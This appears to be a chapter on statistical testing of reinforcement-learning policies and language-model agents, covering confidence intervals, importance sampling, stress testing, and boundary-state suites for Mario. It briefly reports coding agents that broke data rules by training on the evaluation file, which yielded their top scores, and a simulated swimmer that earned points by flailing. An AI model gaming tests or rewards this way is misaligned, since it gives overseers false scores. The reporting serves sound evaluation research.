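The exact binomial interval gives the range of failure rates that fit the observed number of failures, k, reasonably well. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. Four failures in ten runs give an interval from about 12% to 74%. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain it.

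If all ten runs pass, the lower end of the interval is zero, so the tester can use the whole 5% chance of error for the upper end. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 26%. The direct robot's failure rate from E3, 25.3%, is just below this limit. It passes ten runs in a row about 5% of the time.

The tester has to set the number of runs in advance. Someone who repeats batches of ten runs until one has no failures will need fewer than three batches on average, even with a policy that fails 10% of the time.

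### The price of stronger claims

A tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below p. For small p, this is roughly 3/p, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A policy has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would complete all 30,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. If the test allows one failure, it needs about 47,000 runs for the same limit and confidence.

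In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release the car only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of that, the company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles, or 300 million for 95% confidence.

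Comparing two policies costs even more. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of runs per policy is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, this gives about 430 runs per policy.

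| Failure rate | Clean runs to put a policy below it | Runs per policy to tell it from half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 430 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 470,000 |

Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, the Mario agent with the fewest available actions failed 10% of runs in the simplest safety test suite, and the agent with the most failed about 38%. By the formula, 33 runs per agent are enough to tell these rates apart. Each test case had ten repetitions, so a suite with four or more test cases has enough runs to compare the agents. But ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of the failure rate for any one test case. Four failures at one starting point and one at another could easily come from the same failure rate.

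### Giving both policies the same luck

A tester comparing two policies can often use fewer runs by exposing both to the same random events. In a flight simulator, for example, each pair of runs would have the same wind, so a difference in wind couldn't explain why one policy passed and the other failed.

The saving depends on how often the policies fail together. If d is the fraction of pairs in which exactly one policy fails, the bracket in the formula becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)². Suppose again that the failure rates are 10% and 5%. If the safer policy fails only in winds where the other also fails, d is 5%, and about 150 runs per policy are enough. If the other policy shares half of the safer one's failures, d is 10%, and each policy needs about 310 runs. If they never fail in the same wind, each needs about 460, slightly more than with separate random events.

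Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If one policy's behaviour triggers an extra draw, every later event changes, and its run no longer matches the other policy's. To prevent this, the simulator can keep a separate sequence for each source of randomness, or assign a random number to each time step in advance. Some simulators don't allow that much control. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) write that they know of no way to control all the randomness in the driving simulator CARLA, where other vehicles choose their direction at random when they enter an intersection. They warn that this can make results unstable and test cases impossible to repeat.

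### What a fixed seed hides

Using the same recorded events for two policies still leaves many different runs to average over. Some testers go further and use a single seed for every run. Lin and colleagues generate their test cases with different seeds but execute them all with the same seed to limit the effect of chance on their results.

With a deterministic policy, fixing the execution seed makes tests repeatable but prevents the tester from measuring the failure rate across seeds. The direct robot crosses from E3 under about three quarters of all seeds and falls into the lava under the rest. A tester who fixes the seed will measure a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, however many times they repeat the test.

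Adding more starting tiles doesn't average out the luck either, because the runs from all of them use the same seed. If the first random number makes the robot slide towards the lava, the direct policy falls in from all three edge tiles. It is better to draw a new seed for each run and record it. The tester can then replay any failure exactly, and the fraction of failed runs still estimates the failure rate.

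How much variation a fixed seed hides depends on the environment. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, nothing random happens after the start, so the seed matters only if the policy acts at random. In Lunar Lander, the seed also determines the terrain. Before comparing search methods, Lin and colleagues measured how often their four agents fail by running each from 100,000 random starting situations. The counts ranged from 56 failures for Mountain Car to 226 for Cart Pole. For 56 failures, the exact confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.042% to 0.073%. This estimate is precise, but it measures the share of starting situations that end in failure under one execution seed, not how often a given situation ends in failure across seeds.

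### Making rare failures common

A tester who knows what causes failures can make those causes more common in testing and then correct the estimate. Suppose a policy fails only when there is a gust of wind, which happens in one run in a thousand and makes it fail half the time. The failure rate is 0.0005, so ordinary testing shows one failure in 2,000 runs on average. If the tester simulates a gust in half of the runs, about a quarter of all runs fail. Gusts are then 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. The estimate averages 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005, which is the true rate.

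This method is called importance sampling. In general, situations x occur with probability P(x) in normal use, but the tester draws them from another distribution Q, the proposal, and estimates the failure rate as

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. The ratio P/Q is the importance weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every situation in which the policy can fail. To get a standard error of a tenth of the true rate, the tester needs about 200,000 ordinary runs, but only 300 with the extra gusts.

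The estimate can be badly wrong if the policy also fails in a way the tester didn't expect. Suppose it fails once in 2,000 runs in calm weather, which doubles its overall failure rate to about 0.001. About 150 of the 300 runs are calm, and in 93% of such experiments none of the calm runs fails. The estimate is then about 0.0005, half the true rate, and nothing in the results shows that a kind of failure is missing. In the other 7%, a calm run does fail. Its weight is 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so this one failure raises the estimate to about seven times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but many are too low and a few are far too high. Simulating a gust in every run would reduce the number of runs needed from 300 to 100, but it would never reveal the calm-weather failures.

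*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the term under-coverage for a proposal distribution that gives too little probability to some failures. According to the paper, under-coverage can make an estimate collapse even when the proposal produces failures more often.

### Learning where a policy fails

For most policies, nobody knows in advance which conditions make failure likely. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict this. It takes a starting situation x and outputs f(x), an estimate of the probability that the policy will fail from there.

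A network that predicts failures needs examples of them, which a good policy rarely provides. One of the policies Uesato and colleagues tested controls the 21 joint movements of a simulated humanoid and has to keep it standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it falls about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore train the predictor on falls from earlier in training, when the policy was worse. These data already exist, so no extra episodes are needed.

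To estimate the failure rate, the method draws starting situations from their usual distribution, keeps each with probability √f(x), and simulates only those it keeps. It then weights each failure to correct for the selection. Because of the square root, a situation with a 25% predicted risk is five times as likely to be simulated as one with a 1% risk, not 25 times. Uesato and colleagues prove that this choice gives the estimate the smallest variance if f is exact. An inaccurate f makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided f never gets too close to zero.

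Their second test policy drives a car in the TORCS simulator. The starting situation is the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. For each task, they measured how many episodes it takes to find a first failure and how many it takes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The first-failure figures are medians over five policies.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
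|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the predictor to find a first failure in driving, and 3,100 times as many in the humanoid task. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A tester who ran as many random episodes as the policy had trained on would still have had about a 7% chance of seeing no failure.

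The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate by much smaller factors, 14 and 34. With the predictor, finding a first fall takes 33 episodes, but roughly estimating how often the humanoid falls takes 15,000. The estimate takes more episodes because it has to sample every kind of failure in proportion to its importance, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

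Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. The policy chosen using the predictor-based estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

The method assumes that the finished policy fails in situations like those in which its earlier versions failed. If training removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor could rate the new one as low risk, just as the tester with the gusts overlooked calm weather. Uesato and colleagues could check for this in their experiments because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million ordinary episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who needs importance sampling usually can't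 run that many episodes. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary testing alongside and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it won't catch an unforeseen failure that is too rare for ordinary testing to find.

### The most likely way to fail

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the paper's driving example, a search for any failure would return many far-fetched accidents, because another car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment.

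Their method turns the search into a second reinforcement learning problem. An adversarial agent chooses the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft, while the system under test responds as usual. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so likelier sequences earn more. At the end of the episode, the adversary receives a bonus if the system failed and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failure. Without this distance, the penalty would be the same for every safe run, however close it came to failure.

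Because the collision-avoidance software's internal state was hidden, Lee and colleagues had the adversary choose a random seed at each step instead of the disturbance itself. The adversary could then return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs a second system in parallel and looks for events in which only the system under test fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the approach to self-driving cars and reports that an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the earlier tree search, and did so more efficiently.

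The failure rate is the total probability of all possible failures, not just the most likely one. When the direct robot starts from E3, its most likely failure is an immediate slide into the lava, with probability 0.1, but its failure rate is 0.253 because it can also fall in later. The gap can be much larger in a long episode. A policy with a thousand possible failure sequences, each with a probability of one in a million, fails on average once in a thousand runs. With continuous disturbances such as wind speed, the adversary maximises a probability density, so its result isn't a probability.

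The speed of a search doesn't show the failure rate either. On Cart Pole, random testing took Lin and colleagues an average of 491.5 tests to find a first failure, close to the 442 implied by a rate of 226 in 100,000. Their method, which tries difficult starting situations first, took 62.65. Someone who read this as one failure in 63 runs would put the failure rate at 1.6%, seven times too high. A search that finds no failures may have missed the situations where the policy fails. Finding many failures gives developers something to fix, but to estimate a rate from them, a tester has to know how likely the search was to test each situation and how likely that situation is in normal use.

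### Better proposals since 2025

Recent work on importance sampling is mostly about building proposal distributions that cover every kind of failure. If a policy fails in two separate regions, a simple proposal can waste many samples on the safe region between them. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that maps one distribution reversibly onto another, and searches in the transformed space, where samples land closer to the failures. Its tests include autonomous racing and a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses disturbances with many dimensions by combining several simple distributions, each of which varies mainly along a few directions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification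 of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, not only in the limit.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) applies importance sampling to language models that answer grade-school maths problems. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers, and found that failures clustered in a few versions. In a juggling problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort involved the fraction 2/7.

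Their method starts from uniform sampling and repeatedly shifts the proposal towards values that appear in failed problems. It also mixes some of the original distribution into the proposal. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no importance weight can exceed 10. This limits how far one unexpected failure can distort the estimate, though it doesn't make the failure more likely to appear. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many answers as the method for the same precision. On another problem, with another model, it needed between 3.7 and 16.4 times as many, depending on how many answers went into each majority vote.

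Uesato and colleagues had rejected this kind of gradual adjustment because their humanoid fell too rarely to provide a starting point. Kim and colleagues faced the same limit and report results only where they saw enough failures, mostly at rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. The 99.999% reliability in their title would mean a failure rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the lower end of that range.

### Repeated runs of language-model agents

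A language-model agent is also a policy. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on everything that has happened so far, and some of its text is commands to a computer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such agents vary from run to run on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests as the oracle. They ran twelve configurations ten times each, 60,000 attempts in total.

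One of the models was DeepSWE-preview, trained by reinforcement learning to write code. In ten runs with identical settings, it solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the problems, with a mean of 31.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. Across all twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

If the agent had a 31.4% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The measured value is lower because the problems differ in difficulty, and those the agent always or never solves add no variation between runs. This lower figure applies to repeated runs on the same 500 problems. When the results are generalized to other software problems, the choice of problems adds uncertainty, bringing the total back to about 2.1 points.

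Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs. Many published scores come from a single run.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, didn't make the runs repeatable. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and groups calculations can still change which token it picks. In the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs, the first different token came at position 56 instead of position 5. Scores still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and temperature zero also lowered the mean score by 11 points, to 20.4%. In one case with another model, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file and ended with a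 broken patch, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

The variation can also exceed the differences that a tester wants to measure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst combination averages. When they compared combinations using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the combinations apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

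Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of rule-breaking is about 1.5% to 6%. For a combination that broke no rules in its 52 runs, the 95% upper limit on that rate is still 5.6%.

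## Safety test suites built from states close to failure

A good policy rarely fails from a random starting point, so nothing goes wrong in most random tests. To see how the policy handles danger, a tester can start it just before the danger, for example when the car has one second left to brake. The fail frequency then no longer estimates the failure rate in normal use, but nearly every run gives some information about safety. Such starting points are hard to find without a map of the environment. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* finds them while searching for a way to complete the task.

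### Finding a route to the goal

The search explores the environment depth-first, following one route as far as possible before trying another. It takes an action and continues from the resulting state. If that state is unsafe, it backtracks to the previous state and tries another action. If every action from a state fails, the search abandons that state too and goes back another step. It also turns back at states it has already visited, so it never loops. It stops at the first goal state it reaches. The states it visited and didn't abandon form the reference trace.

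The reference trace has to complete the task, but it doesn't have to be efficient. Tappler and colleagues chose a plain search because, in past competitions on Mario and the dungeon game NetHack, symbolic programs did best and found a solution faster than neural networks.

A state on the reference trace counts as a boundary state if the search first went from there into a branch that it had to abandon. Tappler and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP that has two actions, a and b. The search visits eleven states in this order:

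```
state visited:    s0  s1  s2  s3  s4  s5  s6  s7  s8  s9  s10
action before it:  -   a   a   b   a   b   b   a   a   b   b
abandoned:                 x   x   x   x           x   x
```

The last state, s10, is the goal. Leaving out the six abandoned states gives the reference trace ⟨s0, a, s1, b, s6, a, s7, b, s10⟩. The search first went from s1 to s2 and from s7 to s8, and it abandoned both s2 and s8. The boundary states are therefore s1 and s7, where action a led to failure and action b led towards the goal.

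In *Super Mario Bros.*, the search uses only two actions, running fast to the right and jumping to the right. If it tries running first, it runs over the edge of a pit and loses a life. It then backs up one step at a time, trying a jump from each position, until a jump clears the pit. That position is the boundary state, the last one from which a jump still works. The policy's test starts there, even if the policy would have jumped earlier. If the search tried jumping first, it would find a different route with different boundary states.

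Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* that the search took only 8 to 153 seconds for each of the game's first four levels. Training an agent took most of a day or longer on three of the four.

However, the search finds only some of the boundary states, even on its own route, because it identifies a state as dangerous only if it happens to fail there before it succeeds. A boundary state is any state that isn't bad but from which some action can lead to a bad state, so all three edge tiles in the lava grid qualify. If the search starts on E3 and tries "right" first on every tile, it crosses without a slip with probability 0.512. When that happens, it stops at the goal without having abandoned any state, and the tester gets no boundary states.

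The search can also flag a harmless state. If a corridor in a maze ends in a blank wall, every move from the end leads to a tile that the search has already visited. The search then abandons the corridor and flags the junction where it turned in, although nothing there can hurt the agent. This is unlikely in Mario, where the search only moves right and can't return to an earlier position. In an environment where the agent can turn round, a tester should check whether each abandoned branch ended in an unsafe state.

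### How often to repeat an action

When outcomes are random, one failed try isn't enough to dismiss an action. If an outcome has probability p, the chance that n tries all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To see the outcome with confidence c, the search therefore needs

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 21.9, so the search tries every action 22 times. It has to be back in the same state for each try, which is easy if the simulator can save and restore its state.

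Tappler and colleagues set p to the smallest transition probability in the environment and conclude that the search observes all possible states with probability at least c. That guarantee is too broad, because the formula covers only one outcome of one action. When the lava robot tries to move right, it can slip to either side, each with probability 0.1. The chance of seeing both slips in 22 tries is only 81%. If 50 independent cases each have a 90% chance of being seen, the chance of seeing them all is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

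The remedy takes fairly little extra computation. For a 90% chance of missing none of the 50, the search needs about 99.8% confidence for each, which takes 59 tries instead of 22. A harder problem is that p is usually unknown. If the rarest outcome has probability 0.01 and the tester assumed 0.1, 22 tries will reveal it only 20% of the time.

The search ends as soon as it succeeds, so it makes the full number of tries only in states that it ends up abandoning. The main risk is that it abandons a state from which a rare outcome would have led to the goal, and so treats a survivable state as bad. An action on the reference trace that succeeded on its first try may also still be fatal one time in ten, because the search moved on as soon as something worked.

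### Three suites from one trace

Testers of ordinary software often concentrate on boundary values. If a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, they try 17, 18, 65 and 66, because programmers often get the edges of a range wrong. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* adapts this idea to policies. Each test case is a sequence of actions to play before the policy takes over.

In the simple boundary suite, each boundary state has one test case, which is the part of the reference trace that leads to that state. In the example, the test cases are "a", which leads to s1, and "a, b, a", which leads to s7.

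The boundary interval suite adds the neighbouring states on the reference trace, up to a chosen number of steps before and after each boundary state. With an interval size of 1, the example gives five different test cases, starting in s0, s1, s6, s7 and s10. The last is useless because the task is already complete. None of the suite's test cases starts in a bad state, so it doesn't test beyond the boundary as a tester does by trying the age 66.

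The test cases in the action coverage suite start k steps before each boundary state and cover every possible sequence of k actions from there. In the example, k = 1 gives "a" and "b" from both s0 and s6. If the agent has |A| actions, each boundary state needs |A|^k test cases. With five actions, that is 25 for k = 2 and 125 for k = 3. A level with twelve boundary states would then need 300 test cases for k = 2. Running each ten times for 40 steps would take up to 120,000 policy decisions, plus the replays.

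Most of the action coverage cases leave the reference trace, so survival is no longer guaranteed to be possible. In Mario, two badly timed actions can send him over a pit with no way to reach the other side. He is still alive when the policy takes over, but he is already in a bad state, and the policy can't prevent the fail that follows. The suite's fail frequency therefore includes both fails caused by the policy's mistakes and fails that the suite itself made unavoidable. It can still help a tester compare policies on the same cases, since a hopeless position affects them all equally.

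### Running the suites

After the replayed actions, the policy must avoid unsafe states for l steps. The fail frequency is the fraction of repeated runs in which it reaches one. The tester needs to know only whether a run violated safety, not the exact state of the environment, so the method also works when the agent sees only part of the state.

A test case is invalid if its action sequence consistently reaches a terminal state before the policy takes control. This rule removes sequences that kill Mario every time, but not those that kill him in half of the replays. Counting these early deaths as fails would raise the fail frequency even though the policy had made no decisions in those replays. It is better to count them separately, as a measure of how reliable the test case is.

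The choice of l also affects which boundary state a failure is attributed to. If the next pit is only 30 steps away, a 40-step test from one boundary state can end in that pit, and the same weakness then appears under two boundary states. Tappler and colleagues (2024) chose the test length so that each test ends before the next boundary state.

### Results in Super Mario Bros.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* compares three agents trained on the first level for 80,000 episodes each. The tutorial that supplied the training code suggests half as many. One agent could only run fast or jump to the right. Another could also run slowly in either direction. The third couldn't run left, but it could press up and down, which gave it the largest set of actions. The tests used ten repetitions and 40 steps.

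All the suites found safety violations in all three agents. On the simple boundary suite, the agent with two actions failed 10% of the time and the agent with the largest action set failed about 38%. The latter had the fewest problems at the early boundary states. Tappler and colleagues point out that agents explore these states most, since every training episode passes through the start of the level and many end before the later parts. The interval suite also found violations near the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed.

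The comparison between action sets is biased toward the safest agent, which used only two actions. The search that produced the reference trace used the same two actions, so every test case in the simple suite starts in a situation that comes from running fast and jumping. The two-action agent had met many such situations in training. An agent that had learned to approach a pit slowly would instead start at the edge at full speed. Some of the gap between 10% and 38% may therefore reflect how familiar each agent was with the starting states. A tester could check this by building a second suite from a reference trace that uses the larger action set.

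Tappler and colleagues suggest that the reward may also have encouraged recklessness. The agents earned up to 5 points per step for moving right and lost 25 for dying, so five steps at the maximum reward offset the penalty for a death. In another experiment, they trained agents with a sparse reward, which gave 10 points for completing each of the level's five segments, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy. The penalty for dying was still 25 points, which was now half of what an agent could earn by completing all the segments.

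They expected this to make the agents more careful, but after 20,000 training episodes, the agents with the sparse reward failed more often than those with the normal reward in every comparison but one. The exception was the agent with the largest action set on the simple suite. It was safe at boundary state 12, where its counterpart with the normal reward was not, but did worse at most other boundary states, especially early in the level. The sparse reward also made the game harder to learn, so the agents may have died more often because they played worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a relatively heavier penalty makes agents less safe.

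In this experiment, the simple suite found failures at boundary state 11, but a larger suite that included the same test case found none. The two suites ran the test case separately, and chance can easily produce such a disagreement. If the policy fails in 10% of runs, the chance that one batch of ten runs shows a failure and the next doesn't is 0.65 × 0.35, or 23%. A larger suite checks more situations, but it can miss failures that a smaller one found unless the tester reuses the smaller suite's results or runs each case many more times.

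On the game's second level, 1-2, agents trained for 80,000 episodes did considerably worse. The two-action agent was again the safest, but it failed almost every time at several boundary states. The level has more boundary states than the first, so an agent has to get past more dangers to finish. The action coverage suite with k = 2 was so large that the test of the agent with the most actions didn't finish before the paper was due.

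If the game is deterministic, a fail frequency near 100% at a boundary state is the result of the policy's choices, because the search found a way past that state. If the game involves chance, the search may have got past the state by luck, as on the long bridge, so the tester should replay the rest of the reference trace a few dozen times to see how often it succeeds before blaming the policy.

### States that the suites miss

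In a random environment, replayed actions can miss the intended state, as "up, right" often does for the lava robot. If every action has a 1% chance of turning out differently, a sequence of 100 actions goes exactly as planned in only 37% of replays. Test cases for late boundary states have the longest sequences, so they are the least likely to reach their targets. Some of the runs labeled "boundary state 12" may have started in a quite different state, possibly a safer one. Recording the state where the policy takes over would at least show how often this happens.

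The suites also cover only the surroundings of one route. In Tappler and colleagues' grid world with lava, several dangerous tiles don't appear in the suite because the reference trace bypasses them. On the third Mario level, they retrained an agent on examples of safe behaviour near the test cases it had failed. The agent then passed nearly all of its safety tests, but its reward stayed low because it was dying at a point the suite didn't cover. The suite had this gap even though it contained 31 test cases, almost twice as many as the 16 for the fourth level.

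To reach more states, they had the tester replace the policy's action with a random one with probability 1% at each step after the policy takes over. In a test of 40 steps, about a third of runs include at least one random action, which can push the agent off its usual path. A policy that keeps its distance from the lava will survive most of these pushes, but one that walks along the edge will not. The test therefore measures how close a policy comes to danger as well as how often it makes a fatal choice itself. The agent still starts near the same reference trace, though, so distant parts of the level remain untested.

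A further objection is that an agent may never get into these states on its own. The search reaches the edge of a pit at full speed because it has no information about pits, while a trained agent may have learned to jump earlier. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* answers that a safe agent should avoid violations in any situation.

How convincing this answer is depends on what can happen when the policy is in use. Another driver can force a self-driving car into a position that it would never have chosen, and a human driver can hand over control at a bad moment. In such settings, a policy isn't safe if it can handle only the situations that its own actions lead to. In a single-player game that always responds to the same actions in the same way, nothing can push the agent off its path, so it doesn't matter if the agent would fail in a state that it never enters.

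To estimate a policy's overall failure rate, a tester also has to know how often the policy reaches each state. If a policy fails 38% of the time from a boundary state that it enters in one episode out of a thousand, that state adds 0.038 percentage points to its failure rate. If it fails equally often at a pit that it meets in every episode, the pit adds 38 points. The suites give both states equal weight, so their averages can show which of two agents handles danger better, but not which will have fewer accidents. Testers would get the missing weights by recording how often the agent comes near each boundary state in ordinary episodes.

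### Steering the agent with a learned model

A fixed sequence of actions can't adapt if something unexpected happens on the way to the starting state. A tester could instead use a second policy, which can adapt, to steer the agent to a chosen kind of situation and then hand control to the policy under test. Computing the steering policy requires a model of the environment, which the tester may be able to learn from recorded traces.

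The Graz group behind the Mario tests first used such models to protect agents during exploration. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learned MDPs from an agent's traces in slippery grid worlds and used them to build a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) then presented CASTLE, a method for environments whose states are continuous measurements, such as positions and speeds. It left testing trained agents to future work. The conference version (2024), which has the same title, added these tests, and Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), describes them in detail.

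CASTLE starts with 2,500 episodes recorded from an existing agent. If the measurements have many dimensions, it reduces them to the few that best predict the agent's actions. It then groups similar states into clusters and rewrites each episode as a sequence of clusters and actions, with labels for the initial state, the goal and failure. A learning algorithm builds an MDP from these sequences. In Mountain Car, where each state consists of a position and a speed, 16 clusters led to models with 28 to 52 states. The models have more states than there are clusters because what happens after the car reaches a cluster can depend on how it got there.

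The first model is rough, so CASTLE uses it to compute a policy, runs that policy in the real environment and learns a better model from the extra episodes. In the main experiments, it did this up to 25 times, with 50 episodes each time. The recorded agents had passed through between 210,000 and 560,000 different states, and the final models had between 213 and about 1,100 states.

Muškardin checked the models by computing policies from them and trying those policies on the tasks. In Cart Pole, the policies balanced the pole for the required time in 88% of episodes. In Lunar Lander, they landed the craft in 81% of episodes when a person had helped to choose the features of the state, and in 35% when the reduction was automatic. Even a model with the lower landing rate can be used for testing, because it only has to bring the craft to the starting point. The real simulator then determines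 the outcome of each test.

Muškardin chooses starting points by running an agent for 1,000 episodes and examining its Q-values. A large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state means that the choice of action matters a great deal there. A cluster's importance is the sum of these gaps over all its observed states, so clusters that the agent visits often also score higher. Pranger and colleagues also focus on the states where decisions matter most, but they calculate importance from a complete MDP.

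For each of the ten most important clusters, the method improves the model until its policy reaches that cluster consistently. Each test begins with this policy steering the craft. When the craft enters the cluster, the agent under test takes over and plays to the end of the episode. The agent passes if it reaches the goal and fails if it crashes or runs out of time. If the steering policy never reaches the cluster, the run is inconclusive and doesn't count against the agent.

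Some clusters might contain states from which no agent could recover. Muškardin therefore tests two agents from each cluster and compares their fail frequencies. The same steering policy brings both agents to the cluster, so neither starts from easier states except by chance. One agent was trained with DQN, which learns Q-values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

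| | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the DQN agent | 280.2 | 200 |
| Mean reward of the PPO agent | 283.5 | 200 |
| Clusters with a significant difference in fails | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agent that failed more in those clusters | PPO | DQN |

In ordinary evaluation, the two agents performed almost equally in both tasks, and in Cart Pole both had a perfect score in every episode. But when started from the selected clusters, one agent failed more often than the other. The mean reward didn't reveal this difference because both agents usually did well in their own episodes.

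The number of significant clusters is probably too high. The method repeats its statistical test at a 5% significance level as the runs come in, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, or after 8,000 runs at most. With so many repeated tests, it would find a difference between two identical agents far more than 5% of the time. But these false alarms would favour each agent about equally often. If all eight differences in Lunar Lander were false alarms, the chance that they would all favour the same agent, as they do, is 0.8%. For the six in Cart Pole, it is 3%. The agents therefore probably do differ, though perhaps in fewer clusters than the table shows.

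This method addresses two objections to the Mario suites. The steering policy can react to chance events instead of replaying a fixed sequence of actions, and the clusters consist of states that trained agents had entered on their own. Muškardin also checked that each agent under test reaches these clusters. But the method can't test a danger that no agent met in the recorded episodes, because no cluster exists for it. The reference-trace search can find such a danger because it also explores paths that end in failure.

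CASTLE also works only in environments with a limited set of discrete actions, and choosing features by hand took a few hours. The importance scores came from the DQN agent, one of the two agents under test, which might have biased the comparison. Muškardin argues that this is not a serious problem because the DQN agent did better in one task and worse in the other.

### A separate search for every test

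A more recent approach also uses search but does not rely on a single route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) generates many tasks whose starts and goals are spread over the range of possible values. In a grid with lava, for example, these values are the coordinates of the start and the goal. For each task, a planner searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal while avoiding a given set of unfavourable states.

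Like a validation policy, the planner serves as an oracle. If it finds a plan, the task was possible, at least when the environment isn't random. If it finds none, the task may be impossible, or it may need a plan longer than the planner's fixed search depth. To save time, the planner builds its map of the states during the search and uses a heuristic to decide which branches to follow first.

The Mario search looks for dangerous places along one successful route, while the planner checks whether success was possible from a start that the tester had already chosen. A tester could combine the two methods by collecting the points where the planner backtracked in each task. This would give boundary states along many routes instead of one, but it would require one search per task.

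## Comparing performance across starting states and training runs

Nobody knows the best possible score for a Mario level, so an agent's score alone doesn't show how well it plays. It may not even show that the agent does what its designers wanted. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, describe a simulated swimmer that can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. Of the four training algorithms they compared, one averaged 107 points and another 214. The learning curves suggested success, but video replays showed agents that weren't swimming properly.

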